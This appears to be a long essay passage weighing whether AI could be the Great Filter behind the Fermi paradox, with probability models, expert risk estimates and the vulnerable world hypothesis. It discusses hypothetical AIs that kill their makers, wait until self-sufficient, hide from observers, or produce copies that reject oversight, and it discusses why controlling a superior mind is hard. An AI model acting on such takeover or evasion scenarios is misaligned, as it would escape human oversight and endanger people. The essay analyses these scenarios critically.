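How visible a hostile AI would be may depend on where it came from. One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that most hostile AIs would be failed attempts at friendly ones, and that others might be failed military systems. A system meant to look after a whole civilisation indefinitely would probably have broad, open-ended goals even if they had gone wrong. A weapon might have narrow goals, and might well stop when it ran out of targets. This is guesswork, but it suggests that the most ambitious AI projects would produce the most visible disasters.

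Another commenter proposed that AIs become negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, and destroy all life on their planets for that reason. But such an AI would have the same reason to destroy life on other planets, where creatures might also be suffering. Earth has had animals for more than half a billion years, and no AI has come to destroy them.

A more general answer to Rees and Livio is that machines may also be subject to natural selection. Selection requires only that things make copies of themselves, that the copies vary, and that some variants do better than others. An AI that spread across many light years could not keep its copies identical, because messages between them would take years and each copy would have to adapt to local materials. Copies more inclined to spread would become more numerous, whatever the original AI had intended.

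This argument is persuasive about machines that have already begun to spread, and it can explain why their expansion would be hard to stop. It applies much less to an AI that never makes an independent copy of itself, because selection needs a population to act on. Selection might act earlier, while rival groups on the home planet are still building competing systems and the ones that gain resources push out the rest. Its strength would depend on how many AIs there were and how long they competed, and the competition might be over in a few years. Selection therefore can't guarantee that an expansion would start.

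### AI that makes expansion look pointless

The astrophysicist Sergei Popov has suggested an explanation for the silence in which AI doesn't destroy its makers. He published it in Russian in May 2026, and Ivliev summarises it. As civilisations grow more complicated, he suggests, they hand more of their largest decisions to AI. Humans dream of spreading through the Galaxy largely for prestige and romance. A rational adviser would not be persuaded by either, so civilisations that take its advice stay at home.

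Popov's suggestion belongs in the upper right cell of the table, and it lowers s rather than e. It would still be a disaster in Hanson's sense, which includes anything that destroys a civilisation's "ability or inclination" to make visible use of the resources around it. So AI could in principle be the Great Filter without harming anyone. Someone who accepted this explanation would have no reason to infer from the silence that AI kills its makers.

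One of Armstrong's commenters had pointed out that modern states are far richer than ancient Egypt and much better at building, yet no ruler of the past century has had a tomb to compare with the pyramids. People can lose interest in a grand project just as it becomes affordable. If settling the Galaxy is that kind of project, perhaps no civilisation attempts it.

The parallel works only if expansion is as useless as a pyramid, and Ivliev denies that it is. He accepts what Popov says about prestige and gives six other motives that a rational AI could share. Settling other systems would protect a civilisation against a catastrophe at home, preserve its knowledge, preserve its biology, let it study living planets up close, give it spare computing capacity, and keep options open whose value nobody can estimate in advance. He writes the case as an inequality. Let p be the chance per billion years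 of a catastrophe that would wipe out a civilisation with no backup elsewhere, let V be the value it puts on surviving and preserving what it knows, and let c be the cost of a modest backup programme. The backups are worth sending if

pV > c

Since c is tiny for a civilisation that already has industry in space, even a small risk should be enough. The risk is not always small, because a star like the Sun becomes a red giant after about ten billion years, and many stars older than the Sun have already done so.

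The inequality leaves out an important risk, that a backup could become a rival. A copy of an AI ten light years away will receive every instruction at least ten years late, and by then it may no longer accept the original's authority. An AI that had overthrown its makers might take this danger especially seriously. If the expected damage from a disloyal copy exceeds pV, staying at home is rational however few resources the probes need. Ivliev proposes strict limits on copying, with local audits and a way to shut down each site, which would reduce the danger but not remove it.

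Ivliev's stronger objection is that rationality depends on goals. Popov's argument shows at most that a rational AI would reject expansion undertaken for bad reasons. Different civilisations would presumably give their AIs different goals. Ivliev's objection holds if only some of those AIs value survival or knowledge enough to send a few probes, because Popov's explanation requires that almost none do.

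### Expansion that nobody notices

An AI might also expand without being seen. Ivliev expects successful expansion to be quiet. The machines he describes are light, hibernate for long periods, signal rarely and copy themselves only within limits. They use a small fraction of local resources and keep away from living planets. Searches for waste heat from whole galaxies would miss them.

Ivliev argues that if even one old civilisation within reach had built self-sustaining industry in space, its probes should be in the Solar System or nearby by now. There is no clear sign of any, so he concludes that there was probably no such civilisation. This counts against the idea that AIs killed their makers all over the Galaxy and then spread unnoticed. He also considers whether the probes are too sparse, whether they are present but too faint to detect, and whether some restraint binds every civilisation.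 He prefers absence as the explanation because it doesn't require separate civilisations to coordinate.

But his own description of the probes weakens this inference. We would not expect to have found a 10-kilogram object that has lain dormant on an asteroid for a million years, and Ivliev says that searches for artefacts remain underdeveloped. He recommends looking on the Moon, on asteroids and in stable orbits. Careful searches that found nothing there would strengthen his conclusion, but the current lack of evidence for small probes supports it very little.

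Quiet expansion is therefore a real gap in the objection that Hanson and Lewis raise. "That should be visible" holds for an AI that takes apart planets and surrounds stars. It holds less well for one that uses a thousandth of its star's output, since surveys of galaxies have ruled out only civilisations that capture most of the starlight. What tells most strongly against greedy AI is closer to home. The Sun still shines freely into space, and Earth and the asteroids are still here for anyone who wants the material. (An AI that spread at nearly the speed of light might give us no warning, but it has not arrived yet either.)

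This gap is hard to use because the quiet AI and the murderous AI have such different motives. Ivliev's machines are cautious and try to preserve life, including the biology of the species that built them. Garrett's superintelligence kills because it wants energy and space, and the same motive would make it conspicuous. An AI could combine the two by killing its makers out of caution and then hiding from everyone else for the same reason. To stay hidden, it and every copy would each have to forgo nearly all the energy of its star for billions of years.

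### Machines that stop when their makers do

Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes a nonviolent filter in which intelligent species tend to die out because they stop having enough children. A species at the top of its food chain has few offspring to begin with. Medicine then keeps more of them alive, contraception makes having children a choice, and prosperity brings other things to do. Dougan calls this last step the most controversial. He projects that human fertility will settle at about 1.35 children per woman, well below the 2.1 needed to keep the population steady. In his model the population peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084, drops to ten million by about 2550 and reaches ten thousand around 3000.

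As populations shrink, machines will take over more of the work, and Dougan recognises that this raises the Fermi question again, because we must then explain why we see no machines. He answers that machines never become conscious. They remain tools, and they stop working when the last of their makers dies. His evidence is that we don't see machines colonising the universe, as he thinks we would if they became conscious.

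Dougan's reasoning is circular, because it infers from the empty sky that machines do not become conscious and then uses this to explain the empty sky. Consciousness also seems irrelevant to whether machines would spread. Bacteria have spread over the whole Earth without, as far as anyone knows, being aware of it. A probe that mines an asteroid and builds another probe needs a reliable program and a supply of energy, and it would keep following its last instructions even if no one was alive to benefit.

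If Ivliev's guess of 50 to 200 years is even roughly right, humans will be able to build self-sustaining industry in space while there are still billions of them. They would then have several centuries of slow decline in which to launch something, and a strong motive to preserve what they could. A civilisation dying out through falling birth rates would leave the sky silent only if it also refused, throughout its decline, to launch even one durable machine.

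Dougan still has a point about AI's dependence on people, and it holds without his claim about consciousness. Every AI today relies on people to run power stations, mine metals, make chips and replace whatever breaks. If those people vanished, the machines would stop, probably within weeks or months and certainly long before they could build a starship.

### When the AI dies too

This dependence gives the best version of the AI explanation, which is that an AI might become able to destroy a civilisation before it can survive without one. Garrett's nuclear war is one example, Raiden's unstable AI might be another, and a disease that someone designed with AI's help would be a third. In each case AI causes the destruction, and no AI survives whose silence would need explaining.

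One of Armstrong's commenters came close to this idea, suggesting that species might die out just before developing AI, but then pointed out a weakness. Civilisations may discover technologies in different orders, so a fatal technology would filter them reliably only if it always came directly before superintelligence. This is less of a problem if the fatal technology is an early form of AI, which must come before the more advanced kind. But the AI would still have to become deadly before it became self-sufficient, and that order could vary from planet to planet.

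A capable AI with long-term goals would have strong reason to avoid dying in this way. If it needed its makers to keep the power on, it could wait until it had robots and factories of its own. The deaths in this interval would therefore come mostly from wars, accidents, deliberate misuse and systems too incoherent to keep themselves running. The far-sighted superintelligence that outwits its makers, which is Garrett's second danger and what people usually mean by AI as the Great Filter, would survive, and e would depend on its goals.

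The length of the interval also matters. Ivliev places his decisive threshold, self-sustaining industry in space, later than superintelligence. If reaching it takes a century after AI first becomes deadly, there is plenty of time for something to go wrong. But a superintelligence would presumably be good at designing robots and factories, and might reach the threshold in a few years. Garrett's argument depends on AI improving too fast for anyone to control it, and the faster it improves, the sooner it can do without its makers. Slower progress would leave a civilisation exposed for longer to an AI that could destroy it but not survive without it, but would also give the civilisation more time to learn how to prevent that. If a species automated its mines and factories before it built highly capable AI, the interval might be very short.

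## How close to total would the failures have to be?

Some civilisations may well die while AI can kill them but still depends on them. But AI can explain the silence only if there are almost no exceptions, because even one civilisation or successor AI that spread through the Galaxy could be visible to us. This requirement is called non-exclusivity. For example, Peacock (2018) argues in *Fermi and Lotka* that even if self-copying probes are very hard to build, "it would only take one successful effort" to fill the universe with them.

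### If the failures are independent

Let N be the number of civilisations that reached the AI threshold near enough to us, and long enough ago, for us to see what came of them. This can be much larger than the N in the Drake equation, which counts only civilisations that exist at the same time. An expansion that began a billion years ago should still be visible, so the civilisation that started it counts here even if it died out long ago.

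Let p be the chance that a given civilisation among these ends in silent failure. It equals 1 − v, where v is the share that leaves something to see, as in the previous section. If p is the same for all N civilisations and their fates are independent, the chance that they all stay silent is p^N.

The chance that every civilisation is silent shrinks quickly as the number of civilisations grows. In the earlier example, where AI killed nine civilisations in ten and only a tenth of the successor AIs spread, p was 86%. Ten such civilisations would all be silent only 22% of the time, and a hundred only about three times in ten million. If p were 27%, even ten civilisations would all be silent only about two times in a million.

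We can also turn the question round and ask what p would give total silence an even chance.

| Number of civilisations (N) | Required p | Highest tolerable rate of exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.993 | about 1 in 145 |
| 10,000 | 0.99993 | about 1 in 14,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999993 | about 1 in 1.4 million |

When p is close to 1, the chance of silence, p^N, is close to exp(−N(1 − p)), where N(1 − p) is the expected number of exceptions. For an even chance of silence, that number can be at most about 0.7, however many civilisations there are. An even chance is an arbitrary standard, but lowering it to 5% raises the limit only to about three exceptions in the whole Galaxy.

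Garrett's "almost all" is therefore much weaker than his explanation requires. The factors he puts into the Drake equation give one new civilisation every hundred years. At that rate, 50 million would have arisen in the past five billion years, and for an even chance of silence, each one's chance of being an exception could be no higher than about 1 in 72 million. Garrett's factors may be far too high, though, and N may be tiny.

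### When civilisations differ

One objection is that different species would run different risks, so no single p applies to all of them. Whether this matters depends on how the risks differ.

When the differences between civilisations are fixed and known, they make silence less likely, because unequal numbers always have a smaller product than equal numbers with the same average. Two civilisations that each have a p of 0.9 will both be silent with a probability of 0.81. If one has a p of 1 and the other 0.8, the average is the same but the probability drops to 0.80. If 99 civilisations are certain to fail silently and one is certain to spread, their average p is 0.99. The chance of silence would be 0.99^100, or 37%, if all 100 had that average p, but it is actually zero.

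A less extreme mixture shows that dooming most civilisations does little to explain the silence. Suppose that, of 10,000 civilisations, 99% are certain to fail silently and the other 1% each have a 50% chance of doing so. Silence then requires all hundred of the uncertain ones to fail silently, and the chance of that is 0.5^100, or about 8 × 10^-31. The average p in this population is 0.995. If every civilisation had exactly that p, the chance of silence would be about 2 × 10^-22, which is still negligible but some two hundred million times higher.

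The differences could instead be random, with each civilisation's p drawn independently from the same distribution. Each civilisation's overall chance of failing is then the average of that distribution, and the chance of total silence is exactly that average raised to the power N. If each of the 10,000 civilisations has a 99% chance of being doomed and a 1% chance of getting even odds, the chance of total silence is again 2 × 10^-22. This is higher than in the fixed mixture because fewer than a hundred civilisations may happen to get even odds. Not knowing which species are careful and which are reckless therefore makes silence no easier to explain.

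The result is completely different if all civilisations share one p and we don't know what it is. Say we consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The chance of silence is then the average of p^N over all those values:

∫ p^N dp (from 0 to 1) = 1/(N + 1)

For a hundred civilisations this is about 1%. If each civilisation's fate were instead decided by an independent coin flip, the average p would still be one half, but the chance that all hundred were silent would be 8 × 10^-31. The first figure is much higher because the civilisations share the same unknown p, so each silent failure is evidence that p is high and makes the next one more likely.

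Nearly all of that 1% comes from values of p above 0.95. Uncertainty about p raises the chance of silence only because we have allowed that p might be very close to 1 for every civilisation, and something would have to make it that high. The filter therefore needs a common cause, one factor that acts on every civilisation, so that their failures are not independent. If we think there is a 5% chance that such a cause exists and makes silent failure certain, then the chance of silence is at least 5% even for a billion civilisations. Without such a cause, the chance falls towards zero as N grows.

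Some natural dangers could affect many civilisations at once. Wilman and colleagues mention gamma-ray bursts, enormous explosions that might set back life across a large part of the Galaxy. But each civilisation builds its own AI, on its own planet and at its own time, so a common cause of failure would have to lie in something all these projects share. Peacock doubts that any single filter could work with nearly 100% efficiency, at the same stage, on virtually every inhabited planet, and he knows of no physical or biological basis for one. He thinks gamma-ray bursts may come closest, but he isn't convinced that even they are lethal enough. He allows that there may be dangers nobody has thought of yet.

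### A hazard that never ends

So far we have treated the AI threshold as a test that each civilisation takes once, so those that pass are permanently safe. If the danger recurs, even a modest risk can eventually destroy nearly every civilisation, as von Hoerner showed for war. Schneier argues in *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox* that technology increases the damage a few people can do, and that at some point a small group will be able to destroy its whole species: "And if they can, sooner or later they will." One reader replied that many people work to prevent such disasters and get no attention when they succeed.

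Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, turned a similar idea into a model with two quantities. E is the number of actors, whether individuals, groups or states, that have the means to end their civilisation. P is the chance per year that any given one of them does so. The actors behave independently, and the first attempt always succeeds. The chance that the civilisation is still there after y years is then

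C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

This falls to one half after about 0.7/(EP) years. Sotos puts E at about 2 for the Earth of 2018, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. He expects biotechnology to raise E enormously, because a microbe can copy itself and needs no heavy industry. To estimate roughly how many people have the skills, he counted about 180,000 names that appeared on at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He also imagines hospitals that together employ a million people to engineer viruses as treatments for individual patients.

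With a million such actors, and a chance of one in a billion per year for each, EP is one in a thousand. The median civilisation then lasts about 700 years, and after 80 times as long, or 56,000 years, one in 10^24 is left. Sotos points out that this is as severe as a Great Filter needs to be, and his result does not assume that any single event is almost always fatal.

The model is about biotechnology, but the formula applies to any weapon. Sotos says that machine intelligences with the means to end a civilisation would count towards E. He adds that a civilisation of networked machines might fall to an epidemic of malicious software, since designed programs are probably less varied than living things. AI could also raise E by giving many more people the knowledge to build a weapon. However, we can't count every AI system separately, because the model's actors must be independent and a million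 copies of the same system would tend to share the same faults.

A bigger difficulty for the Fermi question is that civilisations would have to fail quickly. Ivliev guesses that humanity could launch lasting probes within 50 to 200 years. If the risk of extinction were one in a thousand per year, 82% of civilisations would still be alive after 200 years. For there to be an even chance that none of a million civilisations lasted that long, the annual risk would have to be about 7%, which implies a median life of only ten years. At a risk of one in a thousand, it would take about 14,000 years to reach the same even chance. Sotos plausibly assumes that civilisations master biotechnology before they become vigorous interstellar colonisers, but his filter requires them to have the weapons for thousands of years before they send out anything that can survive without its makers.

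The figure of one in 10^24 also depends on every civilisation having the same E and P. Sotos argues that any spread around a mean value of P would only shorten lives, so his results are a best case. This is right for actors within one civilisation, where a single fanatic can outweigh any number of peaceful neighbours, but differences between whole civilisations raise the average chance of survival. Suppose 1% of civilisations are a thousand times safer than the rest, with a total risk of one in a million per year. After 56,000 years, about 95% of that group would still be alive, so roughly one in a hundred of all civilisations would have survived instead of one in 10^24. A hazard that never ends therefore also needs a common cause that keeps the risk from becoming low anywhere.

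The danger would also have to last, and it might end in several ways. A civilisation could develop defences that reduced E to zero, or watch its members so closely that P became zero. It could also give up the technology, or spread over enough planets that no single attack could reach them all, though Sotos would treat each settled planet as a separate civilisation with its own E and P. He doubts that defence would work, because there may be a million different attacks, each needing its own remedy, and a remedy is useless unless it reaches billions of people in time. He also says that nobody knows whether anything short of "pervasive and perfect surveillance" could reduce P to zero.

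These doubts are reasonable, but the risk doesn't have to reach zero. If it starts at one in a thousand per year and safeguards reduce it by 1% each year, the risks over the whole future add up to about 10%, and about nine civilisations in ten survive indefinitely. Defence would have to improve steadily for a few centuries, and it is much easier to believe that some civilisations manage this than that they achieve perfect safety. A superintelligence that remained under its makers' control might be very good at this kind of defence, in which case AI would end the hazard.

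Peacock suggests instead that the share of species that survive n threats falls roughly as an inverse power of n, as does the share of scientists who publish n papers. His evidence consists of analogies with publishing, golf tournaments and aerial combat, which he admits are imperfect, since losing golfers can play again. For publications, the share is roughly 0.6/n². If that held for civilisations, about 60 in a million would survive a hundred threats and 15 would survive two hundred. A constant 10% risk from each threat would leave 27 after a hundred and almost certainly none after two hundred. A power law would therefore let more civilisations survive in the long run, and would leave too many survivors to explain the paradox unless the threats were extremely numerous.

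### A simulation that assumes the answer

*A Statistical Estimation of the Occurrence of Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, by Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), describes a computer model of the Milky Way. The model forms stars with Earth-like planets, lets life arise and evolve on them, and sterilises those too close to an exploding star. In each step of a million years, every civilisation also has a fixed probability of destroying itself. The researchers set this probability as an input, and it affected the results more than the other two main quantities they varied. The paper is the usual source for accounts that give the impression that astronomers have found self-destruction to be common. International Business Times' *Chilling Alien Theory*, for example, reported the work under a headline that included the words "High Probability of 'Self-Annihilation'".

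But that probability is an input to the model. Cai and colleagues set it to 0, 0.5 and 0.99, and state that they make no attempt to estimate it. They describe 0.99 as an extreme case and think the true value is unlikely to be so close to 1. The peak number of civilisations depends heavily on this probability. With no self-destruction, it ranges from about 2.8 million to 8.7 million, depending on the other settings. At 0.5 it ranges from about 1,100 to 10,500. Even at 0.99 it is between 25 and 105.

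Even the extreme case is mild compared with the risk in Garrett's argument, because each step of the simulation lasts a million years. A 99% risk over that time equals a constant risk of about one in 200,000 per year, and 99.9% of civilisations would survive the first 200 years. So the simulation provides little evidence about a danger that strikes within a century or two of the invention of AI.

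### Estimates of the risk to humanity

The closest published figures to p are estimates of the chance that AI will ruin humanity. They vary widely, and few are anywhere near the values in the table above.

The best-known survey of AI researchers took place in 2023. It asked three versions of a question about the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024), and the median answer to each was either 5% or 10% (AI Impacts' *FAQ*). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered the most general version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Attendees at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of about 50% when asked a slightly reworded version, but they were a self-selected group. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*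 cites a December 2024 survey with a median of 10%, in which a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives more recent forecasts, from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute questioned in May and June 2026. The median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Most catastrophes of that size would leave survivors, so the chance of extinction should be lower still. In a newer survey, described in Sandle's (2026) *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This shows how worried they are, but someone could reasonably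 want to slow down whether they put the risk at 5% or 95%.

Some individuals give much higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three estimates of the risk of extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, puts it above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, says about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of a catastrophe on this scale at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero.

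If we treat these numbers as independent risks for each civilisation, none of them explains the silence once N is large. At a 50% risk, the chance that ten civilisations would all fail is about one in a thousand. At 70%, it is about 3%. Even at 99%, the chance that a thousand civilisations would all fail is only about 4 × 10^-5. These calculations also overstate the strength of the filter, because the estimates include cases where an AI ruins its civilisation and then spreads, which would not explain the silence.

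A figure like 99% is better read, though, as doubt about a fact that is the same on every planet, and this reading is more favourable to the filter. Someone who says 99% may mean that AI kills its makers in 99 cases out of a hundred, or they may be 99% sure that nobody can ever control a superintelligence. In the second case, p is again unknown but shared. If they are right, essentially every civilisation that builds a superintelligence dies, and the probability of that is 99% whether N is ten or ten million. By the same reasoning, someone who puts the risk at 5% might mean a 5% chance that control is impossible for everyone, which alone would keep the chance of universal ruin at 5%.

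Most of the forecasters seem to think the danger depends at least partly on how AI is developed. Williams's 70% applies if there is no regulation or slowdown, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave estimates that varied fivefold depending on how fast AI progresses. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, make their claim about superhuman AI built with present methods, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. If the danger depends on methods, speed and regulation, a species that builds AI differently may face much less of it.

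None of these figures is a measurement. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, thinks a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is not unreasonable, but he adds that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects, in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Rough judgements can still be good enough for deciding whether to be careful, since 5% and 50% are both alarming. But they aren't precise enough to distinguish a p of 0.99 from one of 0.99993. For 10,000 civilisations, the chance of silence is about 2 × 10^-44 with the first value and about 50% with the second. Only an argument for why the failures must be universal could justify a p that close to 1.

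## What could make very different societies fail in the same way?

A danger can be a serious threat to humanity without being a plausible Great Filter. The philosopher Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, gives the example of asteroids and supervolcanoes. They might destroy many civilisations, but some would be lucky, and the lucky ones could go on to colonise the universe. He thinks a new technology is a likelier filter than a natural disaster, provided that it meets two conditions:

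1. Virtually every civilisation that advances far enough discovers it.
2. The discovery leads almost everywhere to an existential disaster, meaning one that wipes out a planet's intelligent life or permanently ruins most of its prospects.

Bostrom says only that it isn't far-fetched to suppose that such a technology exists. He lists a superintelligence with destructive goals among the possible catastrophes, but doesn't claim that AI meets both conditions.

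The second condition is especially hard to meet because civilisations are likely to differ. The physicist and novelist Brin (1983), in *The 'Great Silence'*, assumed that diversity prevails unless some mechanism enforces conformity. This idea underlies non-exclusivity, a rule the astronomer Ćirković (2009) uses in *Fermi's Paradox* to compare explanations, preferring those that rely on the fewest independent causes. If every civilisation destroyed itself in a nuclear war, that would explain the silence, but each war would have its own local causes, and Ćirković thinks political developments on different planets are very unlikely to be correlated. He raises the same objection to self-destruction through AI.

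A theorem or a law of physics could make very different societies fail in the same way, because it is the same on every planet. Natural selection is a less certain common cause, but it can produce similar results from very different beginnings. The four main candidates for a common cause are that nobody can control a mind superior to their own, that competition favours societies inclined to race, that computing is easier than star travel, and that attack becomes easier than defence.

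### Controlling a superior mind

According to *Social Science Perspective on the Fermi Paradox*, more than half of the several dozen known explanations of the paradox rely on social-science assumptions about how aliens behave. An explanation based on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match those of its makers, could avoid such assumptions. If it is mathematically impossible to ensure that an AI far more capable than its makers will do what they want, it is impossible for every species, whatever its politics.

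The best reason to expect a universal difficulty is that makers can test an AI safely only while they can still stop it, but they need to know how it will behave once they can't. However many tests it passes, they have to extrapolate from one situation to the other. There are also proven limits on checking software. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice showed that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has some given property. (The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either all programs have or none do.)

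Even careful civilisations might fail in the same way. Raiden suggests that there may be a very complicated proof of an AI's safety that convinces most researchers but has a well-hidden flaw. Mathematicians on different planets could discover the same theorems, so perhaps they could also make the same mistake. On Raiden's theory, most of the civilisations that AI destroyed probably thought they had solved the problem of making it safe.

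None of this proves that control is impossible. Rice's theorem rules out a checking procedure that works for every program, but engineers need only one program that they can check, and they can choose a design that makes checking easier. A problem can also be equally hard for everyone and still have a solution, as with Fermat's last theorem, which took humans more than 350 years to prove. If alignment is that kind of problem, civilisations that spend longer on it will do better, and some may solve it before they build anything dangerous.

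Even a proof that control is impossible would establish only Bostrom's second condition. A civilisation that found the proof in time might decide not to build such an AI, so we would still need to explain why nearly all civilisations build one. Raiden calls AI a natural step in the path of progress, and a reader, kithpendragon, replied that this was "a very strong claim to be making from a sample size of one". Even if control is impossible, successor AIs could still spread where we could see them.

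### Competition as a selection mechanism

Competition might explain why civilisations build AI despite the danger, even if not all intelligent species are competitive. If competitive species are more likely to develop advanced technology, they will make up a larger share of the species that reach the AI threshold than of intelligent species overall. This is a selection effect, so it can occur without any individual society changing.

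Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 intelligent species are highly competitive. If half of those develop AI, but only 1% of the other 900 do, then the species with AI are 50 competitive ones and 9 others. The competitive share has risen from 10% to 85%. But the nine others matter more for the Fermi paradox, because any one of them could be the exception to a shared pattern of failure. Selection for competitiveness would have to be much stronger than this to remove them all.

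Selection also acts among the societies on a single planet. For example, Brin describes in Cato Unbound's *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life* (2014) how most human groups that acquired farming and metals soon became hierarchies in which a few nobles and priests ruled a poor majority. Men with swords could take other men's food and women, so they left more descendants. Brin asks whether the same might happen wherever intelligence arises.

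If it does, it may stop most species well before AI. Brin suggests that ruling castes would fear change and never allow spaceflight, and they would have as much reason to forbid machines that could replace them. He credits the advances of the past two centuries to an unusual and unstable arrangement in which rules stop winners from shutting everyone else out, which keeps markets, science and politics competitive. Such societies might well race to build AI, but they also have practice making competitors obey rules.

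A race can push even reluctant people into taking a catastrophic risk. In 1942 Fermi's colleague Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations indicated that it would not. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead left a 1% chance of destroying all life, and that settling the matter would have taken ten more years. The leaders of the American bomb project would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, but they could not have relied on Germany to do so and might have tested the bomb anyway. The same reasoning could apply to any two rivals who can't trust each other, whatever their biology.

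Competition wouldn't drive an AI race in a species without rivals, and it can itself produce such a species if one empire conquers the planet before anyone builds AI. Selection may also favour different traits once travel between the stars is at stake. *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, by Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, suggests that civilisations which care little about the distant future may never carry out such long projects, so only patient ones act on the largest scales. Patient civilisations are less likely to rush into AI, and they are also the ones we should most expect to see.

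### Computers before starships

Garrett's argument depends on AI arriving while everyone still lives on one planet, and physics gives some reason to expect this order elsewhere. By a rule known as Landauer's limit, which Sandberg and colleagues use to estimate how much computing a civilisation could do, an irreversible change to one bit of information requires an energy of at least

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Accelerating one kilogram to 1% of the speed of light takes at least 4.5 × 10^12 joules, enough in principle for more than 10^33 such changes. Real computers use far more than the minimum, but the limits are the same on every planet. Ćirković sees no reason to expect other technological civilisations to avoid the rapid growth in computing that humans have experienced.

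AI may also be necessary for interstellar travel. Bostrom thinks a civilisation would most likely colonise the Galaxy with self-copying spacecraft controlled by AI. If so, it would need some form of AI before it could spread. But a machine that can mine an asteroid and copy itself doesn't have to be more capable than its makers overall, so they might launch one before they reach the AI threshold.

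The most likely exceptions are species that settle nearby worlds early. People first walked on the Moon in 1969, when computers were far too primitive for advanced AI. A species that kept up a similar effort and took less interest in computers might have a self-sustaining colony by the time it built AI. The energy comparison matters much less here, because reaching a neighbouring planet takes far less energy per kilogram than reaching another star at a useful speed.

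The order in which technologies arrive could make societies fail only in combination with another cause, such as a race to build AI or an alignment problem that nobody can solve.

### When attack is cheaper than defence

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

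That condition has three features. States can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from breaking the law. Nobody can reliably solve global problems that require cooperation, especially where national security is at stake. And people have a wide range of motives, so there are always a few who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer badly for it.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. Governments could ban nuclear physics, but students would work out how to make the bomb, and scientists in other countries would discover it independently. After a few explosions, governments might try to confiscate the materials, but some people would already have hidden them. Even if only a tiny fraction of people wanted to use such a bomb, that could be hundreds of people, each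 of whom might destroy a city.

A weapon that is harder to make than this can still be a black ball if a single use does enough damage. In another of Bostrom's examples, five semi-skilled people need a year to make a disease that could kill billions after one release. He thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years in that case. An AI that spread such skills could therefore be a black ball itself, unless it helped defenders just as much.

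The best argument for this as a common cause is that nobody chooses how hard a weapon is to make. On any planet, a nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of material that is difficult and expensive to produce. If physics allows an easier bomb that humans haven't discovered, that bomb is possible everywhere. The argument is weaker for engineered diseases, because they depend on their victims' biology.

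Motives may vary even more than bodies. Bostrom's hypothesis assumes a "recognizably human" range of motives, which other species may not have. If intelligent ants never acted against their own colony, they would have no lone attackers to fear, although their colonies might still fight each other. The hypothesis also explicitly excludes worlds with very effective policing and global government. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, and says that civilisation would not necessarily be doomed if it were.

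His definition of devastation also falls far short of a Great Filter. It requires only that 15% of the world's population die, or that global output drop by more than half for over a decade. He mentions a stricter version that requires extinction or the permanent loss of a civilisation's potential, and only that version could explain the Fermi paradox.

### Societies that might escape

A civilisation can leave the semi-anarchic condition by becoming a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world with one highest decision-making authority that can settle its internal conflicts. Sandberg and colleagues think singletons may be plausible because they can protect young civilisations from dangers of their own making. A singleton can prevent any group from destroying everyone else, by accident or on purpose. If most divided civilisations perish, singletons will also make up a growing share of those that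 remain.

A singleton has no rival to race against and could police lone attackers, so it might escape arms races and easily made weapons. This weakens any explanation that combines the two causes, because civilisations that survive one are likely to survive the other. But a singleton would have no special protection against a flawed proof of safety. Bostrom allows that even well-coordinated decision-makers could destroy their civilisation with a technology because they wrongly believe its benefits outweigh its risks. If no civilisation can control superintelligence, only singletons that refuse to build it would survive.

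Biology could make as much difference as government. Cato Unbound asks whether our ideas of human nature would apply to the descendants of wolves, tigers, bears, herd animals or ants. Solitary hunters might struggle to cooperate well enough to develop advanced technology, but if they managed it, they might do so slowly and without large armies.

Developing AI slowly would hardly put a species at a disadvantage on these timescales. Ćirković cites calculations that the median Earth-like planet in the Galaxy is about 1.9 billion years older than the Earth. A species that took ten million years to get from its first computer to advanced AI would use up only about half a per cent of that lead. It would have had far longer than humans to study alignment, and we could still expect to see what it did next.

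A civilisation might also improve its own minds before building superior artificial ones, for example by genetic engineering or by copying its members into computers. With more capable minds, it would reach the AI threshold later and understand more of what it was building. Ćirković expects the most advanced species to consist of intelligent machines or uploaded minds.

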